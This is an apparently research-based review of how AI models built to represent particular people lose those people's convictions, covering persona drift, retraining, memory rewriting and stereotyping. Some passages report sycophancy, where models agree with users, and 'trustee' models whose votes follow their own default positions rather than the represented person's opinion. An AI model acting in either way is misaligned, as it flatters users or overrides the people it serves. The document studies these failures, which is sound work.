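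A language model produces each new word by combining information from the earlier text, giving each part a weight so that the weights add up to 1. If a model spread the weight evenly, a 500-token persona description would receive half of it in a text of 1,000 tokens, but less than 1% in a text of 60,000. Real models don't spread it evenly, and they can still pick out a relevant sentence from far back. This could be why a model answers correctly when someone asks directly about its persona but makes less use of the description otherwise.

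Li and colleagues support the explanation with a theoretical analysis and a method for counteracting the decay, which compared well with two alternatives. However, the models they tested included GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-chat-70B, which are now several generations old. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest a similar cause as a plausible explanation for the fading of their characters, but they didn't test it.

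The content of a conversation must matter as well as the amount of text. Characters faded faster under everyday requests than in interviews, even when the conversations were equally long. The ADHD personas faded in free conversations but not in scripted ones with the same number of exchanges.

A model may, for instance, be imitating its own earlier replies. After fifty recipes and travel plans, most of its context sounds like a generic assistant, whereas after fifty interview answers, most of it is Gaston talking about himself. None of these experiments isolates this effect, but a researcher could do so by keeping the user's messages the same and replacing the model's earlier replies with more in-character ones.

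Another explanation is sycophancy, or agreement-seeking. Developers train models to give answers that people like, and people often like to hear that they are right. Jiang and colleagues point out that this could incline a model toward whatever view its user holds.

Agreement-seeking can't easily explain why characters fade during requests for recipes, because the user isn't expressing a view that the model could agree with. The same goes for the ADHD personas, whose partner only asked questions. Agreement-seeking is a much more plausible explanation for the debates, but a model may also change its position there because the other side made a good argument. In the reading experiment, the models changed their answers without a conversation partner, so agreement-seeking can't be the only way that a text shifts a model's views.

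To separate agreement from persuasion, researchers could have some partners disagree without giving reasons and others give reasons without taking a side. A model that tends to agree with its partner should move toward the views of the first group, while a model whose views change because of arguments should respond more to the second. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

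### When the default wins and when the interlocutor does

The two pulls in Brockers and colleagues' equation, one from the interlocutor and one from the attractor, help explain these results. In *Persistent Personas?*, the user doesn't pull the character's personality in any direction, so only the attractor's pull is left. The characters still drifted toward the baseline. In the debates between ordinary assistants, the models started from their own default positions, where the attractor's pull is close to zero, so the other side's arguments must have caused most of the movement. In the experiment with human participants, both pulls pointed in the same direction, so their effects can't be separated.

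A model therefore seems to revert to its default when the conversation is practical and nobody takes a position on the view in question. The change may show up mainly in what the model leaves out, since it can still state the view when asked. Users are most likely to move the model toward their own view when they argue a definite position for several rounds, particularly on questions where different models' defaults already disagree. A long text with a consistent slant can have a similar but usually weaker effect. Emotional and philosophical conversations can also pull a model away from its default, but not necessarily toward anything the user believes.

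For Ruth, the riskiest conversations are those where both pulls work against her, such as a long exchange with a polite supporter of the wind farm. Routine correspondence is probably less dangerous for her stated position, but it could make her model less likely to raise the bog unprompted. A human ally, such as a fellow campaigner, might help the model keep her view because, unlike the allied agents in the debates, that person would not drift along with it.

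The relative size of the two pulls is still unknown, because the experiments used different scales and models. None of them tracked whether a model kept a real person's unusual conviction through a long conversation. The method from *Persistent Personas?* would suit such a test. Researchers could send a hundred letters from supporters of wind farms to one copy of Ruth's model, a hundred from opponents to a second, and a hundred about the car park to a third. At ten points, they could ask each copy for its view and give it a decision that the view should affect, then compare the results with Ruth's own answers.

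## Evidence from retraining, stored memory and deployed agents

The experiments so far tested models within a single debate or conversation. Ruth's model would also change between conversations. Its builder might fine-tune it on new letters, software might rewrite its notes about her, and a restart might leave out part of her description.

The most direct way to measure the damage would be to build a model of a real person, update it for several weeks, and then ask the person and the model the same questions again. No published study appears to have done this. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), existing tests of digital twins mainly check how well they predict held-out answers or reproduce patterns of behaviour. The closest study is *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which used data from a project that surveyed the same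 Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. It tested models against all 16 rounds, but it varied the date and the pandemic news in the prompt, not how the model had been updated. Survey panels like the one behind *Synthetic Personalities* already collect the human data a proper test would need, because they follow the same people for years and record how their opinions change.

Without such a study, the evidence comes from research on the separate parts of an update, and most of that research doesn't involve real people's opinions.

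### Why a small, late layer of training comes off first

A model fine-tuned on one person's letters is trained in stages. Pre-training uses trillions of words, post-training uses far fewer, and the letters are a tiny addition at the end. In 2024, Ji, Wang and colleagues argued in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further training undoes the effects of a small later stage long before those of the large first one, a tendency they call elasticity.

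Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so the compression rate shows how well the model still fits each set of texts it learned from. The model has limited capacity. When a new set of texts arrives, the model has to fit some of the old ones less well, and the total cost is lowest if the small sets bear most of the loss. Roughly,

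size of a data set × loss of fit to it = the same amount for every data set

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data. The rule holds only up to constant factors, and its proof assumes a particular distribution of frequencies in the text. It also treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, though in practice it learns them one after another.

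To test the idea, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models with the most positive training wrote the most positive text at first, but they lost this tendency fastest once the negative training began. The decline was steep at first and then slowed.

Ji and colleagues explain the steep fall by distance, although the size rule alone would suggest that more positive training should protect a model. A model that training has moved further from its pre-training behaviour returns to it faster, and the return slows as the model gets close. The fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

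Some reversal is unsurprising here, because the second round of training taught the opposite of the first. In a different experiment that avoids this problem, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive stages of ordinary fine-tuning, then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Moving back to an earlier stage was easier than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, though in some the difference was tiny.

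Ruth's builder would have no reason to train her model on the opposite of her views. A closer parallel is *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, in which Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on harmless instructions and measured how much of their safety training remained. They sorted the examples by how strongly each would change the model's weights, known as its gradient, and trained separate copies on different groups of 3,000.

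| Examples used | Safety score kept, Qwen 2.5 | Safety score kept, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradients | 62% | 72% |
| Random | 73% | 78% |
| Middling gradients | 83% | 88% |

The examples with the largest gradients also left the models' answers closer to the pre-trained model's and further from the safety-trained model's. This fits the elasticity account, although Bach and colleagues call the evidence for the mechanism preliminary.

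### What elasticity could mean for one person's letters

Neither study covered a person's opinions, so what follows is an inference. Twenty years of Ruth's letters might come to two million words, about a millionth of a pre-training set of two trillion. If the size rule applies to them, later training would weaken the model's fit to her letters long before it affected what the model learned in pre-training. Training harder on the letters at the start might not help much, because the models that had moved furthest from their pre-trained state also returned towards it fastest.

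The new material could do damage without mentioning wind farms. In Bach and colleagues' study, the examples with the largest gradients were mostly questions with very short answers, which clashed with the models' usual long replies. A batch of one-line notes about membership fees could therefore do more damage than a long letter from a developer.

In both studies, models moved toward their pre-training data, which includes the writing of campaigners, developers and everyone else, and not toward the even-handed Assistant that post-training produces. Elasticity therefore can't by itself explain why simulated partisans drift toward a model's default position, though it could contribute. Ruth's letters would be a smaller layer than the post-training data, so by the size rule their effect would fade first, leaving the Assistant in place, at least for a while. Neither team tested a model with all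 three layers: pre-training, post-training and one person's writing.

### When a model learns from its own output

Suppose the builder trains each new version of Ruth's model on letters that the previous version wrote. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which a model loses the variety of its original data, starting with the rarest cases. Model collapse can happen even without the steady pull toward the prior in the repeated-update recursion, because rare cases drop out of a sample by chance.

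As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the letters mention the vaccine Ruth distrusts, and that each version learns from 100 letters written by its predecessor. Even if every version copies these proportions perfectly, the chance that none of the 100 letters mentions the vaccine is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If that happens, later versions can't learn her view from their predecessors, and the model can only give its default answer when someone asks about the vaccine. A subject that comes up in half of the letters has practically no chance of disappearing in one round.

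If the copying went on indefinitely, the vaccine would disappear from 98% of such chains and end up in every letter in the other 2%. The average across many chains would remain 2% throughout. A study that averaged over many people's models could therefore find no change in how often a rare view appears, even though almost every model that once produced it no longer did.

Keeping original data in the training set prevents much of this loss. If two of Ruth's own letters about the vaccine go into every round of training, the view can't vanish from the material by chance. But the builder needs to know which letters are hers, which gets harder once her archive also holds letters the model wrote in her name.

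### How a stored profile changes

Many systems keep a written profile that software revises after conversations, instead of retraining the model. *AI YOU Town* describes a prototype in which people's digital twins meet and talk. The software keeps up to 20 recent turns of conversation in full. Every ten turns, it compresses the oldest ones into a summary, and a model rewrites the twin's profile using the previous profile and the recent dialogue. The profile covers identity, speaking style, values, boundaries and recent commitments. The twin answers from this profile and the recent turns, not from the whole history.

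The software also scores personality traits from 0 to 1 and updates them by a version of the shrinkage formula:

new score = (old score / v + observation / u) / (1/v + 1/u)

Here v is the variance of the old score, and u is the variance of the observation, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in it. The design treats a twin's simulated conversations as new evidence about its owner. Suppose Ruth is not very agreeable and has a score of 0.2 with a variance of 0.05. Her twin writes a polite letter, which the software scores at 0.6 with a confidence of 0.8. Her score rises to 0.28. After ten such letters it is 0.49, and its variance has fallen to 0.014. The profile has moved well away from Ruth, but the lower variance makes it look more accurate.

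The design partly protects against this by linking each summary to the original conversation. The software periodically compares the two and repairs inconsistencies. In tests of 100 turns with eight fictional characters, twins with a regularly rewritten profile scored 4.48 out of 5 for fidelity, compared with 3.61 for twins with a fixed description and the full history. Rewriting also reduced changes in personality for three of four models in a game of accusation and persuasion. But the agents in that game had fixed target personalities, and the software could refer to them at every rewrite. A real person's profile has no such target unless the builder keeps the original record. The team acknowledges that tests with fictional roles can't establish that twins are faithful to real people, and that it hasn't run a long-term study with users.

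*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also found that repeated rewriting does harm. It tested agents that wrote themselves lessons while solving puzzles, and in the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its notes came from. When the agent only added notes, its accuracy was 70% if it couldn't see the old ones while writing and 50% if it could. The harm therefore came both from overwriting and from old notes affecting how the agent interpreted new experience. The second effect could happen just as easily with notes about a person.

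In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) followed notes about people's conversations through four rounds of rewriting. They counted changes to the stated time of an event and to whether it was described as planned, uncertain or real.

| Notes with a change | Gemma, first version | Gemma, round 4 | Qwen, first version | Qwen, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 8.4% | 69.7% | 7.0% | 91.1% |
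| Planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The rounds also differed in their settings and in which notes they included, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole increase to rewriting. In one of their examples, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The stored note described her as actively building the academy with her friends' support. Ruth's profile could similarly change from "might accept turbines on the old quarry if the access road avoids the bog" to "accepts turbines on the old quarry" without anyone having argued with her.

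### When a model fills in the gaps

A model that writes a profile may also add details the person never supplied. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such additions in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They had six open models expand basic census details, such as age, sex, race and state, into profiles of about a million invented Americans. Some profiles gained only facts such as income and occupation. Others also gained values and political views, and the fullest were free-form life stories. The models then answered questions as these people.

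The more of a profile a model had written, the further the answers moved from real public opinion. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the profiles and answered the questions, profiles with only census details produced the result closest to the actual 2024 presidential election. With full life stories, every state voted Democratic in the simulated election. The pattern also appeared when one model wrote the profiles and another answered. On other subjects, the invented people increasingly preferred environmentally friendly cars, the humanities and *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

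One possible reason is that the life stories were more positive and emotional than the simpler profiles, with frequent words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship or conflict. The model that wrote the profiles also chose any political views they included, so its assumptions could affect the answers before the simulated survey began.

The people in the study were invented, and the models added to their profiles without replacing anything known about them. The study therefore doesn't show that model-written text would override a statement from Ruth. The risk is greatest on topics her record doesn't cover. If a model adds "cares deeply about clean energy" there, later answers may use the phrase as though it came from her. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) points out that deployed memory systems tend to keep what they have stored, so the phrase could last a long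 time.

### Whether memory drops unusual preferences

Ruth's opposition to wind farms depends on the damage to the bog, and a summary can easily lose a condition like that. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, checks for this problem. In one test, a character draws elaborate maps only after a negotiation, and the test checks whether the system remembers the condition or just that he draws maps. Another checks whether a system wrongly treats two compatible preferences as a contradiction and deletes the older one. An environmentalist's opposition to wind farms could look like such a contradiction. Each of the four memory systems tested had its own weaknesses, and retrieving more memories or using a stronger language model rarely helped.

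*MemFail* doesn't compare common preferences with unusual ones. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) came closer to that comparison in *Know It, Act on It*. They gave 16 systems the conversations of 50 invented people with 1,000 preferences, some of which fitted stereotypes about the person's background and some of which didn't. They tested each preference with a direct question and with a task that didn't mention the preference but where it should make a difference.

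The systems recalled typical preferences about as well as the others. But when GPT-4o-mini had the whole conversation history in its prompt, it acted on remembered preferences more often if they fitted the stereotype. When the same model used a separate memory system, the pattern reversed. Feng and colleagues suggest that a retrieved memory overrides the stereotype.

This is encouraging for Ruth, with some reservations. The preferences were mostly matters of taste, habit and health rather than contested convictions. Also, to pass the second test, a system's answer had to suit the preference better than the same model's answer without memory. That may favour unusual preferences, because an answer without memory will often already suit a typical one. But GPT-4o-mini with the full history was scored the same way, so the scoring can't easily explain why the pattern reversed.

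Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the preferences that people had stated outright, but only 49% of those they had revealed in passing, such as in an email they wanted help with. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which the memory system Mem0 was enough for a correct answer to the direct question but not for the task. Supplying the original conversation fixed 31% of them. Another 53% succeeded only when the prompt stated the preference explicitly, and 16% failed even then. If convictions behave like these preferences, one sentence in which Ruth states her objection and its condition may help more than a dozen letters that imply it.

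### An agent that lost its place in the prompt

A stored description also has to reach the model, and Fraile Navarro's October 2026 study of the agent Paul shows that this can fail suddenly. The agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. When Paul's description was present on every turn, none of 46 tests failed, including a word-for-word replay of the original incident. This result counts against Fraile Navarro's first suspicion, that automated status checks sent by the software had gradually displaced the persona.

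The failures happened only when the software resumed a session without the description in the system prompt (the standing instructions for a conversation). In one logged session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters in the first turn to 27,478 in the second.

When the description was missing, a single status check caused a failure in all ten sessions, and fifteen checks did no more harm than one. After a conversation with a person that was full of references to Paul's character, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. The status checks and the conversation differed in both content and sender, so it's unclear which difference protected the persona. Restoring the description restored the persona in ten out of ten sessions.

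Without the description, the agents reverted to the model's default identity, Claude, and this was sometimes hard to notice. When the user's greeting didn't include Paul's name, all ten agents replied normally but called themselves Claude when asked who was speaking. The software would also have discarded 9 of the 37 failed replies before they reached the user, because they contained only an automatic acknowledgement.

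The study covers one model family and one kind of software, and the developers have since made the software resend the description by default. The result still matters for any long-term test of a person-specific model. If Ruth's model answered like a generic assistant in June, it could have lost her views gradually over months, or the description could have gone missing from the prompt that morning. Only a record of the full prompt on every turn would show which had happened.

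### Facts that agents recall but leave out

An agent can also be given a description that has little effect on what it volunteers. Zhao and Zhao tested this in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, a benchmark published in September 2026. They installed 16 invented identities in agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6. Each identity included a name, a mission, a way of addressing a collaborator and a "direct parent", the identity immediately before it.

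All 48 agents named the parent when asked directly, but only one did when asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. In those descriptions, 14 agents gave their own name and 39 mentioned the label of the software they ran on.

As with self-reports in long conversations, direct questions alone would have missed the omission, but the wording of the request explains much of it. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao explicitly asked for the name, parent, mission and form of address, again in four sentences. Seven of the eight descriptions then included the name, the parent and the form of address, up from none. In a separate test, changing only the software's label in the startup text increased mentions of the agent's name from one to seven, but all eight descriptions still omitted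 the parent.

"Where you come from" is also a vague way to ask about a parent, and the study tested invented facts rather than convictions. Ruth might well introduce herself without mentioning wind farms, so if her model leaves them out, that is a loss only where she would have mentioned them.

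## Which views are most at risk

The risk to a view depends on how many people hold it and how far it is from the underlying model's default position. Rare views are often far from the default, but not always.

| | Close to the default position | Far from the default position |
|---|---|---|
| Common among people | We should limit carbon emissions. (Little risk) | The law should ban abortion, or allow it only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. (At risk) |
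| Rare among people | The health-care system puts my medical needs above everything else. (Little risk) | A vaccine that most people accept is unsafe. (Greatest risk) |

Models can lose even views that many people hold. In a large 2020 survey of American voters, 32% of respondents chose one of the two restrictive answers to a question about abortion. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, put the same question to GPT-4 without describing a person, and its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to choose an abortion. Toubia and colleagues' models similarly understated people's support for deportations.

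Religious views may be especially at risk. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human answers and scored their predictions on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally common. When five of the best models predicted a specific group's answers instead of the whole population's, their scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were, but only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. The test used questions on which groups differ most, so these drops are probably close to the worst case.

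Complete trust in the health-care system is probably uncommon, but models are at little risk of losing this view because they would probably predict it anyway. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that people leaned slightly toward disagreeing that the system puts their medical needs above all other considerations, while models of individuals mostly agreed.

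### Views that don't fit the rest of the person

Ruth's opposition to wind farms is incongruous because few environmentalists share it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested how well seven models, now several generations old, could express such views. Each persona combined a group label with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The models wrote statements in each persona's voice, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite.

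On political topics, the statements supported the assigned opinion 92.5% of the time when it was typical of the group and 75.9% of the time when it wasn't. Across politics, race and gender, the average gap was 9.7 percentage points. Some of the failed statements argued for the group's usual opinion even though the prompt specified the opposite.

Such combinations of views are common. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

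By contrast, the models' default positions hardly predicted which opinions they could express. They were better at expressing the opinion they favoured by default on only 51.5% of questions, barely more than chance. The table above is therefore at best a rough guide for a model that has just read the opinion in its prompt. The default may matter more later, as it did in the simulated debates.

Unusual combinations may not be harder to predict than common ones. In a more recent study, *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how groups such as Black Republicans answer survey questions. At first, the predictions looked worst for the rarest combinations, but surveys reach few people in these groups, so the survey results are noisy. After the researchers corrected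 for this noise, rare combinations were no harder to predict than common ones. For Republican atheists, noise accounted for 0.099 of the apparent error of 0.277, and the remaining 0.178 was below the average for typical groups.

This is good evidence about combinations of group labels, but it doesn't explain away the gap Liu and colleagues found. They compared each statement with the opinion in the prompt, so small survey samples couldn't have added noise to their target.

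Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that models given two labels for a group mostly answered as if they had been given only one. This happened with typical and unusual groups alike. If Catholics are 10 points more likely than average to support a policy and young people are 4 points less likely, young Catholics should be about 6 points more likely to support it, and real groups do follow such sums closely.

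To show this, the researchers compared the models' errors for each pair of labels with their errors for each label alone. In 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, the errors for the pair were closer to those for one label than to the sum of both. Because of noise, this would happen 40% of the time even if a model combined labels perfectly, and 84% of the time if it always ignored one. GPT-4o-mini's 78% is about 87% of the way from combining labels perfectly to always ignoring one.

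The models ignored race and religion too often, given how strongly these affect real opinions. The labels that GPT-4o-mini ignored were mainly those of minorities, such as Black, Hispanic, Jewish and atheist respondents.

If convictions behave like labels, a model of Ruth could act on "environmentalist" and ignore "defender of peat bogs". Rennard and Xypolopoulos caution that a life story or an interview might work better than a list of labels. Fine-tuning might not, since *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* reports that it tends to average out quirks like Ruth's.

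### Minority opinions within a group

A model can also lose a view that a large minority of a group holds. Li and colleagues described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, and recorded the probability each model gave to every answer on abortion and unauthorised immigrants.

In 40% of these groups, more than 95% of respondents to the voter survey gave the same answer on abortion. With GPT-4 and the largest Llama model, the share of groups with such near-unanimity rose to 80%. On immigration, it rose from 30% in the survey to almost all groups with GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models. The smaller Llama models came close to the survey figure on abortion, although their answers were more uniform overall than the respondents' answers.

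The real difference is probably larger than these figures. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per group, and some groups must have been much smaller. A group with one respondent is always unanimous, so people appear to agree more in the survey than they really do.

Li and colleagues suggest how a model could lose minority views even without biased training data. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy. A model that always answers "support" matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while one that gives each answer as often as the group does matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If training rewards matches, the model does best by never giving the minority's answer.

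However, pre-training scores the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word, rather than rewarding matches in this way. The best score goes to a model that gives probabilities of 60% and 40%. The argument fits post-training better, because developers reinforce the replies they prefer at that stage.

The minority views a model loses can depend on what the prompt includes about each person. When the descriptions included religion, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion switched from the most permissive option to allowing it only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life. Only 23% of the survey's respondents had chosen this more restrictive answer. So a model could lose the view of a Catholic who opposes abortion if the prompt leaves out her religion, and that of a Catholic who supports abortion rights if the prompt includes it.

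### Distrust and other extreme answers

Wu and colleagues studied distrust of the health-care system using 500 digital twins, which ran on GPT-4 with profiles from Twin-2K-500. The twins rated ten statements about the system from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a study published in 2004.

The twins' ratings varied less than the jurors' on all ten statements. Their standard deviation averaged about 0.6, compared with 1.1 for the jurors, and they chose the ends of the scale less often. The twins also expressed less distrust than the jurors on six of the statements and more on the other four. On the statement about receiving high-quality care, the twins' average distrust was 1.4, compared with 2.6 for the jurors.

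The twins and the jurors represented different people, surveyed about two decades apart, so some differences in the averages may reflect real changes in opinion. The narrower spread is harder to explain that way, and it fits the mega-study's finding that models are less accurate for people whose politics or religious attendance isn't moderate. A strong trait may also weaken during use, as it did in the long conversations that Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues studied.

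Wu and colleagues suggest that models see few extreme views in training or that safety measures filter them out, but they didn't test either idea.

### Outlooks that many people disapprove of

Models also have trouble playing selfish or malicious characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model then deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character.

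| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, well before outright malice. An ordinary user who bargains hard and puts their own interests first may therefore be harder to represent than a generous one. The models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats.

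Yi and colleagues blame safety training because the villains' most heavily penalised traits included hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. But characters described as loyal received higher penalties than manipulative ones at all three moral levels that included both, and loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. The researchers also didn't test the models before post-training, so they can't show that it caused the drop.

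*SimBench* found a similar weakness using real people's answers. Even the best models often predicted responses to a questionnaire on Machiavellianism (the willingness to manipulate others for gain) less accurately than a guess that every answer was equally common. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 out of 100 for predicting responses to a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism, so models don't always fail on outlooks that many people disapprove of.

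### Strong tastes and views against scientific consensus

In Brockers and colleagues' debates, models drifted toward scientific consensus, but on matters of taste they drifted only toward neutrality. If models of particular people drift the same way, a model of someone who distrusts a vaccine could end up trusting it, while a model of someone who loves sushi might only become lukewarm about it. The loss of enthusiasm would be easier to miss, because the model's answers would never directly contradict the person's views.

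Models did poorly on both kinds of view in *SimBench*. When predicting belief in conspiracies and how funny people find particular jokes, they often scored worse than if they had assumed that answers were spread evenly across the options. Few developers would train a model to reject a taste in jokes, so safety training probably doesn't explain the poor scores on jokes.

### Three explanations and how to test them

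A view might be at risk because it is rare in the training data. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that training text over-represents dominant views and that predicting the next word smooths over outliers. If they are right, the loss should already appear after pre-training, and a harmless view should be as likely to be lost as an equally rare offensive one.

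Another possibility is that developers train models against certain positions. If so, the loss should appear only after post-training, and it should affect the views developers discourage, even those that many people hold.

A model might also infer a person's views from stereotypes about their background. Whether it lost a view would then depend on who held it. For example, a model might keep a landowner's opposition to wind farms but lose Ruth's identical opposition.

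The best way to separate these explanations is to compare the same model before and after post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this with three pairs of models, using 59 survey questions about the economy. Before post-training, the differences between demographic groups in the models' answers were only about 70% as large as the real differences. After post-training, they were larger than the real differences. The smaller differences could come from the training data, but the exaggeration appeared only after post-training and looks like stereotyping.

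*SimBench* compared 13 such pairs. Post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, and made them worse on the questions that divided people most. This suggests a loss of minority answers, whatever their content. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the earlier versions' answers from word probabilities but asked the later versions to state percentages.

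Some losses are present before post-training. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that, before post-training, Llama 3.1 8B kept race 10.8 points less often than race's real influence on opinion warranted. Post-training changed this figure by only 0.6 points. Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern.

The evidence that post-training works against particular positions is weaker. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models trained on human feedback expressed assigned opinions more reliably than models trained only on example answers (90.3% against 81.1%). The improvement was greater for opinions associated with liberals and women than for those associated with conservatives and men, so this training seems to have helped some positions less than others without suppressing any outright. But the two sets of models also learned from different data, which could explain part of the difference.

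Studies also disagree about how much models stereotype. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in models' answers. The most capable of their four models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest. By contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a persona's whole demographic identity changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

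Part of the disagreement may come from how Chen and colleagues measured stereotyping. If all simulated conservatives answer 2.1 and all simulated liberals answer 1.9, politics explains 100% of the variation, even though the groups hardly differ. The measure can't explain all of the disagreement, because Chen and colleagues also found that models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

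How much a model exaggerates also depends on the trait. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effect of party on opinions but didn't exaggerate the effect of race. Ruth's environmentalism is probably more like party than race, since it predicts much of what a person is likely to believe.

None of these studies tests all three explanations on the convictions of real individuals. To do so, researchers could choose equally rare views, some harmless and some that developers discourage. They could then build models of people whom each view fits and people whom it doesn't, and test them using versions of the underlying AI model from before and after post-training.

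### Should a model keep a mistaken conviction?

Suppose Ruth is wrong about the vaccine. Her model could pass on her distrust, or it could refuse to repeat a claim that might harm someone. Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for elected representatives, who can act as delegates and follow their voters' opinions, or as trustees and use their own judgment.

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) sides with the delegate and proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that votes on each law according to its owner's preferences. The owner's vote would count even if experts thought it mistaken, as in an ordinary election. Lavi acknowledges that the proposal is optimistic and deliberately simplified. One difficulty is that a preference can depend on a false belief. Ruth wants children to be healthy and thinks the vaccine harms them, so an agent that follows her aims might vote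 differently from one that follows her opinion.

Edmund Burke made the classic case for trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI and test the downsides of acting as a delegate or a trustee. They see a case for trustees where experts agree, but concede that expert consensus can be wrong, that trustees risk paternalism, and that delegates better preserve people's autonomy.

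Their experiment used 100 invented American voters and four models. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how much the voter would gain from each option. In the simpler version, the score for an option was

score = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

where α is the weight on the short term. The model then voted for the option with the higher score.

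Suppose Ruth's model rates a wind farm at 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and rates blocking it at 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term. If α, the weight on the short-term ratings, is 0.8, blocking wins 64 to 40, but if α is 0.2, the wind farm wins 70 to 46. All four ratings come from the model, so its default position can decide the vote even though Ruth's opinion hasn't changed.

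On issues where experts agree, trustees with a long-term view moved closer to the experts; for example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on contested issues, they moved toward the models' defaults. Support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and GPT-4o's agreement with its own default on contested policies rose from 63% to 83%. The votes of Republican and low-income voters changed most.

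The apparent benefit may have the same cause as the bias. Every model's default view already matched the expert consensus where there was one, so the trustees might have just been following their defaults. Testing this would require an issue on which a model's default is wrong.

Ruth's opposition to wind farms is a judgment about priorities, not a factual error, and a trustee would produce much the same result as erosion. Her view on the vaccine is a harder case. In letters, her model could report that she distrusts the vaccine without asserting that it is dangerous, which would record her view without presenting a false claim as fact. But if the trust votes on whether to require the vaccine for its volunteers, her model still has to choose how to vote.

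## Trials of methods for keeping a person's views

Suppose a builder wants Ruth's model to keep her opposition to wind farms. The simplest method is to keep reminding the model who it represents. The builder can also change how the software presents a conversation, train the model to stay in character, or store Ruth's description in a different form. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but mostly on invented characters and seldom on opinions.

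### Reminders during a conversation

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, from September 2026, compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with strong or moderate signs of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each side. After every four turns, all four models rated the latest messages on 18 symptoms without seeing the student's description. The total score could range from 0 to 54.

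One group of conversations had no reminders. In a second group, the software inserted a two-sentence reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24, and in a third it inserted the full description after the same turns. In two more groups, the software inserted the same texts only when the rating had moved by about 4.3 points or more from the first rating.

In the sixth group, a separate model acted as a monitor. When the rating had moved far enough, the monitor received the student's description, the last four messages, and a table of each symptom's first and current ratings. It then wrote two to four sentences about which behaviour to show more or less of in the current situation. For example, if the student had stopped getting distracted, the monitor might suggest losing track of the conversation while talking about homework. Like every reminder in the trial, this instruction applied to one reply and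 was then removed from the conversation.

| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
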